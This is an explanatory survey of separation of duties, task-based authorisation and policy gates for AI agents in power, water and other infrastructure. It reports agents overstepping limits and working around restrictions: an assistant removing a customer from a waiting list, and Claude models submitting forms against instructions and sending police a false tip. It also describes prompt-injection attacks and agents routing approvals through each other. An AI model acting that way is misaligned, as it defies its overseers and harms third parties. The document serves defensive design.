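# Separation of duties and task-based authorisation for AI agents in critical infrastructure

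## Separation of duties, task-based authorisation and AI agents

Separation of duties means that no party may complete every step of a sensitive action alone. Task-based authorisation grants only the permissions a task needs, and only while the task lasts. Both ideas are decades older than AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools. Such agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure (power, water, health care and other services a country cannot do without), according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Their use raises the questions of who else must agree before an agent acts and how long the agent keeps the power to act.

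Suppose an electricity distributor connects an agent to its control room. The agent's job is to move load off a substation transformer that is running hot. It reads temperature data, the maintenance calendar and email from contractors, then drafts a command to open a breaker, the switch that cuts the current to a line. In the simplest installation, the agent works through one account that can draft the command, mark it approved, send it to the substation and write the log entry. The account can do this for every substation in the region at any time. The agent could cut power to a district by mistaking one line for another, or kill someone by closing a breaker on a line where a crew is working.

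Separation of duties would divide that account's functions. The agent would still draft commands, but a shift engineer would give the approval, which is a recorded decision by an authorised party that one specified action may go ahead. A policy gate, the component outside the model that allows, refuses or refers each proposed action, would check that the approval matches the command. The executor, the only component that holds the credentials to carry out approved actions, would then send the command. The log would go to a store that the agent cannot write to.

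The account in the simple installation has standing permissions, which an identity holds all the time, whether or not its current task needs them. Under task-based authorisation, the distributor would instead issue a task grant, which is the set of permissions for one job, with its conditions and expiry. The grant might let the agent read the sensors at this substation and propose one command for each of two named breakers until eleven o'clock. A role ceiling would set the most that the distributor may ever grant to any task assigned to a given role. A ceiling for load-balancing work could rule out changes to the relays that protect the line, so that no grant for that work could permit them.

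Separation of duties and task-based authorisation help prevent different mistakes. Under separation of duties alone, the agent could still propose a command for any breaker in the region at three in the morning, and a tired engineer could approve it. If the agent's permissions were limited to its task but nobody checked its commands, it could open the wrong one of its two breakers.

### Where the principles come from

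In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for computers that several people share. One was least privilege, which means every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Another was separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the point to Roger Needham and gave two examples, the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command. The policy gate comes from a third principle, complete mediation, under which the system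 checks every access to every object. The paper presented all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review.

Clark and Wilson, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), drew on the accountant's version of separation of duties. Military security had concentrated on keeping secrets. They argued that businesses usually care more about integrity, meaning that their records are correct and match what is in the warehouse and the bank, and that the people best placed to falsify those records are staff authorised to use the system. Bookkeepers had long dealt with this by splitting a purchase among several employees, so that the person who orders the goods does not also confirm the delivery and authorise the payment, and fraud requires collusion. Clark and Wilson turned this practice into formal rules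 that a computer can enforce. Their version differs slightly from the two-key lock, which guards a single opening, because it divides a series of steps among several people, as the substation requires.

### Roles and tasks

Least privilege depends on whether "the job" means a post someone holds for years or a task that takes a few hours. Role-based access control uses the first meaning. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) describes how an administrator assigns permissions to a role, such as pharmacist or shift manager, and then assigns people to that role. Anyone in the role can use its permissions.

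Roles were attractive because they simplified administration. An organisation's functions change more slowly than its staff, so administrators rarely have to do the slow, skilled work of deciding what a pharmacist may do, and they can easily add or remove pharmacists as staff change. Sandhu and colleagues cite a study of 28 organisations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found that a role's permissions changed slowly compared with its membership. Roles also make it easier to find out who can do what. They can support separation of duties too, for instance by requiring both an accounting clerk and an account manager to issue a cheque and barring anyone from holding both roles.

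Roles often give people more permissions than their current task needs. A pharmacist who is only checking stock still holds the permission to dispense. This surplus was tolerable with human staff, probably because training, professional licences, fear of dismissal and the limits on how much one person can do in an afternoon kept it in check. The basic role model openly relies on the user's judgement, since members of a powerful role choose whether to leave it switched off until they need it. Sandhu and colleagues defined a user as a human being. They noted that the concept could be extended to robots and other autonomous agents, but set that possibility aside for simplicity. They also left sequences of operations outside the model, such as the steps a purchase request goes through before it becomes an order.

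Task-based authorisation starts with sequences. In *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, Thomas and Sandhu (1997) modelled authorisation on a signature on a paper form. Any sales clerk may be entitled to sign a sales order, but one clerk signs order 1208. The signature permits certain actions for a limited time. Its electronic counterpart, which they call an authorisation-step, records who could sign, who did sign, which permissions the signature switches on and how often each may be used.

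A step has a life cycle. It lies dormant until a task invokes it. If processing succeeds, it becomes valid and its permissions switch on. Each use lowers a count, and at zero the permission switches off. An administrator can put the step on hold, which suspends its permissions without cancelling them. After the last permitted use, or when someone revokes it, the step becomes invalid and the system deletes it. Thomas and Sandhu put the contrast with older access control in two lines:

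$$P \subseteq S \times O \times A$$

$$P \subseteq S \times O \times A \times U \times AS$$

In the older scheme, each permission in the set *P* is a triple of a subject from *S*, an object from *O* and an action from *A*. An entry might be "agent, breaker 3, open", and it holds until somebody removes it. Task-based authorisation adds *U*, the counts of use and validity, and *AS*, the authorisation-steps. The entry then becomes "agent, breaker 3, open, once, under the step the engineer signed at ten past nine".

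Without that link, Thomas and Sandhu argued, permissions take effect too early or too late and probably remain active long after the work is over, because no administrator can follow the progress of every task by hand. The argument is persuasive, but the paper offers no measurements because they were still building a prototype, and the scheme works only if somebody has written down the steps of the work. Offices that process orders could do that, but for people whose work varies from hour to hour, a role was cheaper, and few employers had reason to pay for more.

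### How an agent differs from a member of staff

An agent's work also varies from hour to hour, which makes tasks hard to specify, and the agent lacks most of the checks that made roles tolerable for people. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need to take.

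Ordinary software follows paths that a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an AI agent typically receives a goal from a user and chooses the operations as it goes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. The assistant can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Either method produces the report, but using the hosted service discloses the records to another party, and permission for one method does not necessarily cover the other. Completing the task therefore does not show that the agent stayed within its authority.

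GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) recounts a small Australian incident that shows the same thing outside the survey literature. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. Human receptionists improvise too, but most would see that the request did not cover removing another customer.

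Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which they may follow instructions hidden in material they read as if those instructions came from their user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line of text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may do so. Forged letters can fool people too, but a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, with no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV. Programmers can reliably prevent the comparable attack on databases, but David C thinks this may never be possible for prompt injection, and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do.

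The actions a misled model can take depend on whose authority it carries. A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story, described there as nearly true, about a company that sold computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no right to touch that file gave its name as the destination for some debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler's code was correct, but the program held authority from both the user and the company and had no way to specify which to use.

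An agent with standing permissions is in the same position as the compiler, but it is also vulnerable to redirection by anyone who can get text in front of it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit log looks legitimate because it records every action under a trusted identity. Granting permissions only for the task would have given the attacker less authority to misuse, and requiring separate approval for payments would have prevented the attacker from releasing money with the agent's authority alone.

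AI agents can propose commands faster than a person can review them. An engineer who spends two minutes on each command can review thirty an hour, while ten agents that each propose one command a minute produce six hundred. Unless the policy gate can approve or reject routine commands automatically, the engineer must either approve most commands without proper review or delay the agents' work.

An operator can start a second copy of an agent in moments, and the two copies can formally count as two parties with separate accounts. But unlike two employees, who have different experience and would each risk their career by colluding, two copies of one model may misread the same document in the same way, so a single deception can obtain both approvals. If the copies also share credentials, nobody can tell from the log which one acted.

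Some agents can also start other agents to handle parts of a job. Delegation means passing part of one's authority to another person, agent or service. Managers delegate to people who have been hired and whom colleagues can name, whereas a sub-agent may exist for only a minute. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can also carry on working after its parent has changed the plan. Delegation also extends trust between agents, so if one agent accepts whatever another sends it, an attacker who controls the second has a way into the first.

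### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

Since 2001, United States law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Other countries define it in their own ways, but almost all include electricity, water, health care, transport and communications.

Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines, so mistakes can injure people. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which mentions dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic. It sorts the equipment into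 levels, with sensors and motors at the bottom, then the controllers that regulate a single process, then the control-room systems that supervise a process or a whole site, and the company's business network at the top. Language models typically work at the top level, sometimes on data that the operator has exported from lower levels. Nearer the machinery, AI is usually a narrower predictive model, which might detect a failing bearing. The agent in the substation example works much further down than is typical, on equipment with strict timing requirements that an AI system may not meet.

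Not every dangerous action passes through OT. A hospital's prescribing software is ordinary information technology, and a wrong dose can still kill.

### Advising, preparing and acting

How far separation of duties and task-based authorisation need to constrain an agent depends on its role. An agent that advises gives information to a person, who decides what to do and does it. For example, it might report that a transformer is overheating and that moving load to the northern line would help. An agent that prepares actions writes the exact command, which does not run until someone approves it. An agent that acts can cause the command to run without a further decision by anyone else.

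An agent that only gives advice can still cause harm. CISA and its partners warn that a language model can generate plausible but false information, and an operator who believes it may damage equipment. When an agent also prepares commands, the human has a smaller role, because the engineer judges a finished command and may see only the reasons that the agent supplied. Separation of duties matters most between preparing a command and carrying it out, because that is when the proposal takes effect.

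An agent's credentials determine whether it can act or only advise. If its account can operate a breaker, an instruction to "only advise" does not remove that ability. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply the latest patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both.

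## Rules that keep steps of a task in different hands

The patching agent could delete the firewall logs because one account held two permissions that a careful company would never give to the same employee. Static separation is the simplest rule against this: no party may hold both of two conflicting roles at any time. If $R(p)$ is the set of roles that party $p$ holds, and the company has declared $r_1$ and $r_2$ to be in conflict, then

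$$\{r_1, r_2\} \not\subseteq R(p) \quad \text{for every party } p$$

If $r_1$ is "installs updates" and $r_2$ is "manages logs", the agent could hold either role but not both. An administrator can check this once, when assigning the roles, without monitoring the agent's work. However, the rule is inflexible. A control room with three engineers on the night shift cannot easily assign some permanently to drafting commands and the others to approving them, because one absence could stop the work.

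Dynamic separation lets a party hold both roles but not use both in one task. Write $\pi_t(s)$ for the party that performs step $s$ of task $t$. Then

$$\pi_t(\text{draft}) \neq \pi_t(\text{approve}) \quad \text{for every task } t$$

An engineer may draft a switching order on Monday and approve a colleague's on Tuesday, but may not approve their own. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents AI agents may rely on, applies the same rule to each version of a document. A version's author must not publish it, even if they also hold the reviewer's role. The interface that changes a document's status makes this check, so a faulty program on the user's side cannot skip it.

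Many role-based systems use a looser form of dynamic separation, in which a user cannot activate two conflicting roles in the same login session. This restriction does not depend on what the user did before changing roles. That matters for an agent because what it read under one role can still be in its context when it takes on the next.

History-based separation closes the gap by letting a party's earlier actions limit its later ones. In 1989 Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalised a rule for market analysts, who must not advise a company if they know a competitor's secrets. They sorted files by company, and companies into classes of competitors. For a file $f$, let $y(f)$ be its company and $x(f)$ its class, and let $H(u)$ be the files that analyst $u$ has already opened. The analyst may open $f$ if and only if

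$$\text{for every } g \in H(u): \quad x(g) \neq x(f) \ \text{ or } \ y(g) = y(f)$$

A new analyst may open any file. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst may not open Oil Company B's, but may still open Bank A's because banks and oil companies do not compete. An agent that prepared electricity-market bids for rival generating companies would need a similar rule.

Brewer and Nash applied the rule to the human analyst rather than to each program the analyst runs, because otherwise an analyst could open both oil companies' files by using two programs. An operator who treats every new agent session as a new party lets an agent get around the rule in the same way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a permission system that prevents this. The session's record keeps the permissions the agent has held, including those it has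 given back, and sub-agents inherit the record. The agent cannot clear the record by asking for a new session, because the system opens one only when the owner starts a task.

The record cannot track data that the agent passes to an unrelated party. Brewer and Nash addressed a similar leak, in which one analyst copies Oil Company A's figures into Bank A's file and a colleague who advises Oil Company B reads them there. They allowed an analyst to write to a company's file only if the analyst could read no other company's identifiable information. Taken literally, this rule prevents an analyst with two clients from writing to either client's file.

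### Certified procedures and access triples

Assigning steps to different people achieves little if their shared software lets any of them change any record. Clark and Wilson therefore put a program between the user and the data. In their 1987 model, staff change protected records only through certified procedures, which are programs that someone has examined and found to take the records from one valid state to another. A payment procedure, for example, might refuse to run without a matching order and delivery note. The system also keeps a list of access triples:

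$$(\text{user},\ \text{procedure},\ \text{set of records})$$

The system refuses any combination of user, procedure and equipment that is not on its list. One such triple might let the load-balancing agent run "propose breaker command" on breakers 3 and 4. The agent could not use the same procedure on breaker 5, even if another user could. Someone has to check that the list as a whole respects separation of duties, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

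Under Clark and Wilson's scheme, an agent should be treated as a user rather than a program. The scheme requires any procedure that takes in unchecked data to handle every possible input correctly or reject it, and nobody can certify a language model to that standard while it remains open to prompt injection.

The scheme fails if an agent writes a script and then runs it, because the script is a new procedure that nobody has certified. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend their own abilities, offers a pattern in which one agent builds a program and another runs it. The builder cannot run the finished program, the runner cannot change it, and the approval specifies the program's exact bytes. The pattern is optional, so it protects only the operators who adopt it.

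### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Suppose two lines feed a water pumping station. An engineer approves opening the breaker on one of them, which is safe while the other carries the load. An hour later a colleague approves opening the breaker on the other line, for an equally good reason, and the pumps stop. Both approvals were proper, and neither engineer approved their own request. Spreading approvals over more people can make this accident more likely, because each approver sees fewer of the changes.

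Data can leak in the same way. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send external email. It can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) points out that several agents can produce the same result together, when one reads from a sensitive source and another later writes related values into a different application. A policy gate that checks each action separately will miss both cases.

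Muruaga's remedy is a list $X$ of banned pairs of action types. If $H$ is the set of action types already used in the session, the gate refuses an action of type $a$ when

$$\text{there is an } h \in H \text{ such that } \{h, a\} \in X$$

The agent may use either half of a banned pair, but not both. It could still reach some forbidden results through intermediate steps that no banned pair covers, so Muruaga also bans certain longer sequences of steps when they occur in a given order.

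Muruaga proves that under these rules no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden result. The proof assumes that the gate checks actions one at a time, that the list stays fixed during the session, and that for every forbidden result the list contains at least one pair of actions that are both required to produce it. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because someone has to think of every forbidden result beforehand.

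Muruaga tested the effect of leaving a pair off the list, using 544 data-theft cases from InjecAgent, a public benchmark. All the thefts succeeded without the gate, none succeeded with the full list, and 39.9% succeeded with a single pair removed. The zero is close to what the proof guarantees for a list that covers these attacks, so the 39.9% is more informative about a real installation, where the list probably has gaps. The benchmark also has 510 cases in which the agent does harm directly, and 60.4% of those succeeded despite the full list because they needed only one action, which a ban on pairs cannot catch.

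Muruaga's full set of checks also lowered the share of legitimate tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a live model carries out office, banking and travel tasks. The loss was 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve actions that the gate had held back. The gate keeps its history for only one session, so it does not catch a forbidden combination spread over several sessions.

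Parkinson and colleagues would make an agent pay more as it approaches a banned combination. They adopt the Rule of Two, under which no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for changing things or sending data out. The price of further permissions rises by a factor of

$$s = \frac{1}{1 - \varphi}$$

where $\varphi$ is the fraction of the banned combination that the session has reached. One of the three properties gives 1.5 and two give 3. The system refuses the third outright. The agent pays from a budget that refills over time and can see the prices when it plans, so it has a reason to choose the method that needs less authority, provided its designers have made it care about the budget. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested whether it would. In the simplest substation installation, the agent has all three properties, because it reads contractors' email,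 sees network data and controls breakers. Moving the breaker credentials to a separate executor takes away its direct control.

A ban on combinations does not limit repetition. An agent that may open one breaker may open forty in a row, so the operator also needs a limit on the total:

$$\sum_{i} c(a_i) \leq B$$

Here $c(a_i)$ is the amount that the $i$-th action counts towards the task's limit $B$, for instance the number of customers it disconnects.

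Delegation makes a shared limit harder to enforce. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is authorised to buy one item and lets two other agents buy one each. Both stay within their own limits, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the system must check what remains of the shared limit and reserve it in one indivisible step, so that two agents cannot both claim the last item. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, deducts whatever a parent agent gives a child from the parent's own budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a handover could increase the parent's budget, and the developers had to correct this.

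### Whether anyone can finish the task

Each of these rules excludes some parties from some steps, so together they may leave a step that nobody can perform. Brewer and Nash saw this in their own scheme, where a firm with five competing oil companies as clients needs at least five analysts, and may need more if several of them open the same company's files first.

Computer scientists call the general question the workflow satisfiability problem. *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints* (2015) describes a workflow as $W = (S, U, A, C)$, where $S$ is the set of steps, $U$ the set of parties, $A$ the list of who may perform which step, and $C$ the set of constraints. A plan is a function $\pi: S \to U$ that assigns each step to one party. It is valid if every party is allowed to perform its steps and every constraint holds. Separation of duties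 is the constraint $\pi(s) \neq \pi(s')$. The opposite rule, binding of duty, is $\pi(s) = \pi(s')$, and might require the engineer who isolates a line to also return it to service.

Take the four steps of drafting a breaker command, approving it, releasing it to the executor and auditing the result, and require a different party for each. The distributor has three independent agents, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and allows all of them to perform any step. There are $3^4 = 81$ ways to share out the work, and none is valid, because with four steps and three parties at least one agent must take two steps. Now add a shift engineer, $h$, who may only approve. One valid plan is

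$$\pi(\text{draft}) = a_1, \quad \pi(\text{approve}) = h, \quad \pi(\text{release}) = a_2, \quad \pi(\text{audit}) = a_3$$

The engineer has to take the approval step, because otherwise the three agents would again have to split four steps. The agents can divide the other three steps in six ways, so there are six valid plans.

Even with four parties, the task may be impossible to complete. If $a_2$ and $a_3$ may only audit, then $a_1$ is the only party that can draft or release, and the task fails. If every step needs a different party, the task can be completed exactly when every group of steps has at least as many permitted parties as steps. Drafting and releasing do not meet this condition, because they are two steps with only one permitted party.

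An early assignment can also make a feasible task impossible to finish. If $a_3$ is the only agent that may audit and the gate lets it draft the command, nobody is left for the audit. Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues (2015), in *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints*, therefore want a solver both to check a workflow's design and to build the monitor that enforces it at run time. Such a monitor could stop $a_3$ from drafting and wait for another agent. The engineer may also fall ill halfway through. *Security Constraints in Temporal Role-Based Access-Controlled Workflows (Extended Version)* (2015) describes this as the resiliency problem, which concerns what happens to a plan if some permitted users become unavailable while it is running. The example has no resilience, because without the engineer it is back to three parties.

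### How hard the question is to answer

It is easy to check whether a task has a valid plan when every step needs a different party, but harder when only some pairs of steps do. A graph can represent the problem, with a dot for each step, a line between any two steps that need different parties, and a colour for each party. If everyone may perform every step, a valid plan colours the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2013) recounts that Wang and Li used this link to graph colouring to prove that the problem is NP-hard even when separation rules are the only constraints. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly. Trying every plan for twelve steps and fifty parties would take $50^{12}$ attempts, or about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$.

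Real workflows usually have few steps, often far fewer than there are users, and Wang and Li saw that this could rescue the calculation. They looked for methods with a running time of

$$O(f(k)\, n^d)$$

where $k$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the size of the whole input and $d$ is a constant. The function $f$ may grow explosively, but it depends only on the number of steps, so adding parties costs little. Problems with such a method are called fixed-parameter tractable. *Valued Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2015) summarises what Wang and Li proved: the method exists if all the constraints are separation or binding of duty, and is highly unlikely to exist for arbitrary constraints.

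Later work, much of it by Jason Crampton, Gregory Gutin and their co-authors, extended the method to more kinds of rule. These include rules that do not depend on who the individuals are, such as "at least three parties must take part". Crampton and colleagues also extended it to rules about groups, for example that the drafter and the approver must come from different departments. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Workflow Satisfiability in the Presence of Seniority Constraints* (2012) gives a method for rules that require a more senior approver when the hierarchy is, roughly speaking, close to a tree.

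Other results in this field are lower bounds on the running time of any method. Those that rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the standard logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, have lost their support. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Lance Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog of Fortnow and Gasarch (2026). According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm's running time grows roughly like $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$, only a little slower than exponentially. Wang and Li's NP-hardness proof does not use the hypothesis and still stands. The methods for small workflows still work, though faster ones may now be possible.

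For an operator of AI agents, having to know the steps in advance is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. The distributor can list the four outer steps of a breaker command and test whether it has enough parties for them, but it cannot do this for the steps the agent chooses while drafting.

### Agents that approve their own requests

The constraint $\pi(\text{draft}) \neq \pi(\text{approve})$ only compares two names. Among employees, two names usually mean two people who can each refuse, but an agent that can start or instruct another agent can supply the second name itself. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an analysis in which the company Kovrr writes that a human cannot approve their own request but agents can, "by routing through each other". The agent has then in effect approved its own draft, even though the records show two parties.

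In the worked example, suppose that $a_1$ started $a_2$ and can instruct it. The two should count as one party. The distributor then has three independent parties for four steps, even with the engineer, and the task is impossible again. A better constraint would put each agent in a group with whoever started it or can instruct it. If $\sim$ means "in the same group as", the rule becomes

$$\pi(\text{draft}) \not\sim \pi(\text{approve})$$

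This rule has the same form as the one about departments, so the methods of Crampton and colleagues should apply. The operator will find it harder to identify the groups, which requires a reliable record of which agent started or instructed which. If one coordinating agent directs all the others, they form a single group, and any independent approver has to come from outside it. The rule also applies to people. An engineer who tells an agent what to draft and then approves the draft has approved their own request, although the review may still catch the agent's mistakes.

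*L3M* has a built-in rule that an agent can issue grants to its children but never to itself. That rule does not make a child independent of its parent, so the operator must also prevent a child from approving what its parent proposes. In *Concordat*, the model can request a human decision but cannot make it. The decision comes from a function that the application's developer supplies. The developer must ensure that a person answers, because a function that passed the request to another agent would again leave the decision to an agent.

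An agent can also influence an approver that it did not start and cannot instruct. A policy engine that always returns the same verdict for the same facts will still return a wrong one if the agent supplies false facts. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) therefore requires that the decisive facts come from components other than the agent under evaluation, or be obtained by the policy engine itself.

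It is unclear how often agents approve one another's bad requests in practice. Jing did not test collusion between agents, and Muruaga's basic assumption was that an attacker controls only one party in the chain.

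## Placing the approval gate and the executor outside the model

The easiest way to separate duties is to write the rule into the agent's instructions, so that it drafts a command and then asks for approval before sending it. Jing tested this on three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra). All three received the same instruction to get explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each then judged 150 proposed actions five times. They let openly dangerous operations through in 349 of 447 readable decisions (78.1%). When the dangerous action was disguised, 94.7% of attempts succeeded.

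These figures overstate how often the models disobeyed. Jing counted a request for approval as if the agent had then granted it, because an agent working with no human present might do so. A model that followed the instruction and asked could therefore still count as having let the operation through. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on dangerous operations, but it asked for approval in about a third of all its calls, so its score probably includes many such requests. The models' inconsistency is harder to explain by the scoring. Even at the setting that minimises randomness, five runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, and an operator cannot rely on a check that may give different verdicts on the same command.

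In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its own models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not bar submitting forms.

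Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, though Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. The company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, it also said that training alone may not prevent such actions and that its automatic blocking tools had stopped every reported case in tests. Those tests were easy, since Anthropic already knew the cases. Some models had also found ways around limits built into their web tools, so moving a check outside the model helps only if the check covers every route to the action.

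### One command from draft to audit

Jing's design places a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor between the agent's reasoning and the machine it acts on. Jing built it for an agent that handles files and runs commands on a computer, but the design also suits the substation.

The agent is the planner. It writes a structured request that names an operation from a fixed list, such as "open", and fills in set fields, such as "breaker 3" and "before eleven o'clock". The gate then only has to compare fields. Free text can express the same action in many ways, and a gate that searched it for forbidden phrases would miss some of them.

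The gate returns one of three verdicts. It might allow a request to read the transformer's temperature, deny a request to change a protection relay, and return "ask" for a request to open a breaker. An "ask" verdict sends the request to the shift engineer. In Jing's system, an unanswered request counts as refused after a fixed time, and the log doesn't attribute that refusal to any individual. A denied request can go ahead only if someone explicitly overrides the gate.

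The executor then checks that the approval is genuine, unused and for this command. If so, it sends the command to the breaker and records that the approval has been used. The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved, but it cannot approve or send commands. In the substation, the division might look like this:

| Component | May read | May write | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
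| Planner (the agent) | Sensor data, maintenance calendar, email | Requests | No breaker credentials |
| Policy gate | Requests, policy, task grant, state of the network | Verdicts and approvals | The key that signs approvals |
| Executor | Approved requests and their approvals | Commands to breakers, records of use | The breaker credentials |
| Auditor | The log and the policy | Reports | No power to approve or act |

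The agent must not be able to write to the gate, its policy file or the log. Jing learned why this matters in one test with the protections switched off, when two attacks reached the live installation and deleted a protected file. Jing restored the file and repeated the test without the attacks that could reach the installation.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) specifies an executor that acts only when given a signed token that identifies the exact action, the policy version, an expiry time and the state of the data behind the decision. A misled model can still propose a harmful action, but it cannot make the token needed to carry it out.

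A gate enforces only the rules someone has given it. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls and tests them on AgentDojo with two agent models, Gemma and Llama. Without the gate, attacks on banking tasks succeeded 46.5% of the time against Gemma and 44.1% against Llama. With the gate, none of those attacks ran. Across all four groups of tasks, the benchmark counted only three attacks that ran, all on travel tasks. In one of them, Llama emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy did not forbid. The count left out payments that attackers diverted to the account's existing payees, and nine runs in which Llama carried out deletions an attacker had ordered.

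The gate also depends on correct descriptions of the tools. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) deliberately mislabelled tools that change things as "read-only", and unsafe actions got through in 97.1% of 9,584 security cases, compared with none when the labels were correct. If a distributor's engineers file "reset relay" under diagnostics, the gate will let it through every time.

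### Approving the exact content

Suppose the agent writes a file of switching commands and the engineer approves it. Four minutes later the executor runs the file, but by then the agent has reread its email and changed breaker 3 to breaker 5. If the approval identifies the file only as "this morning's switching plan", the executor will run the altered version. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the file changed after it was checked and before it was used.

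The usual defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. In practice, changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. If $x$ is the content that the engineer approved and $x'$ is the content the executor is about to run, the executor goes ahead only if

$$H(x') = H(x)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. The approval must also be unexpired and unused.

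The fingerprint has to cover the file that will run as well as the request that describes the action. Jing's first version left out the file, and in a live test of seven ways to change the content after approval, two deleted a decoy file. Jing then made the gate and the executor each recompute the file's fingerprint, and none of the seven ran. The benchmark has 31 cases in which an attacker alters approved content or misuses an approval. Adding the executor's check of the file raised the number blocked from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%).

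A web page can change while the user is approving an action on it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a page that shows a payment to Alice, then substitutes another payee when the form is submitted. The proposed defence records the recipient and amount the user approved, compares them with the request leaving the browser and stops the action if either differs. It ignores differences in spacing and capital letters to avoid needless refusals. The approval screen takes its details from the form itself, because a button labelled "Save draft" may send money. The paper leaves to future work a systematic test of the defence against pages that change themselves.

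An approval can also become wrong while the command stays the same. After the engineer approves a command to close the line's breaker, a crew might start work on the line. The fingerprint would still match, and the command could kill someone. *Mind the Gap* (2025) explains that agents are prone to such errors because they check something in one step, reason about it and act in a later step, and conditions can change in between. The paper tests three remedies: rewriting the prompt, monitoring for changes, and merging the check and the action into one tool. Together they reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

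A stricter remedy makes the approval depend on the facts behind it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. If the company blocks the supplier after the approval, the approval lapses, even though the command has not changed. The substation's executor could likewise reject a command if, since the approval, anyone had registered a crew on the line or moved a related breaker. Someone would have to choose those facts carefully, because an approval that depended on every temperature reading would lapse within seconds.

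Even an approved command in unchanged conditions can do more than the approver expected. In the invoice example, the database automatically adds a notification whenever an invoice changes. Zhang and colleagues built a system, EffectMatch, that compares the approved changes $A$ with the changes $E$ that the command made:

$$A = \{\text{invoice 4711: pending} \to \text{paid}\}$$

$$E = \{\text{invoice 4711: pending} \to \text{paid},\ \text{new notification}\}$$

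The two sets differ, so EffectMatch cancels both changes before the database saves them. If it cannot determine everything the command changed, it treats the outcome as uncertain and does not let dependent work continue automatically.

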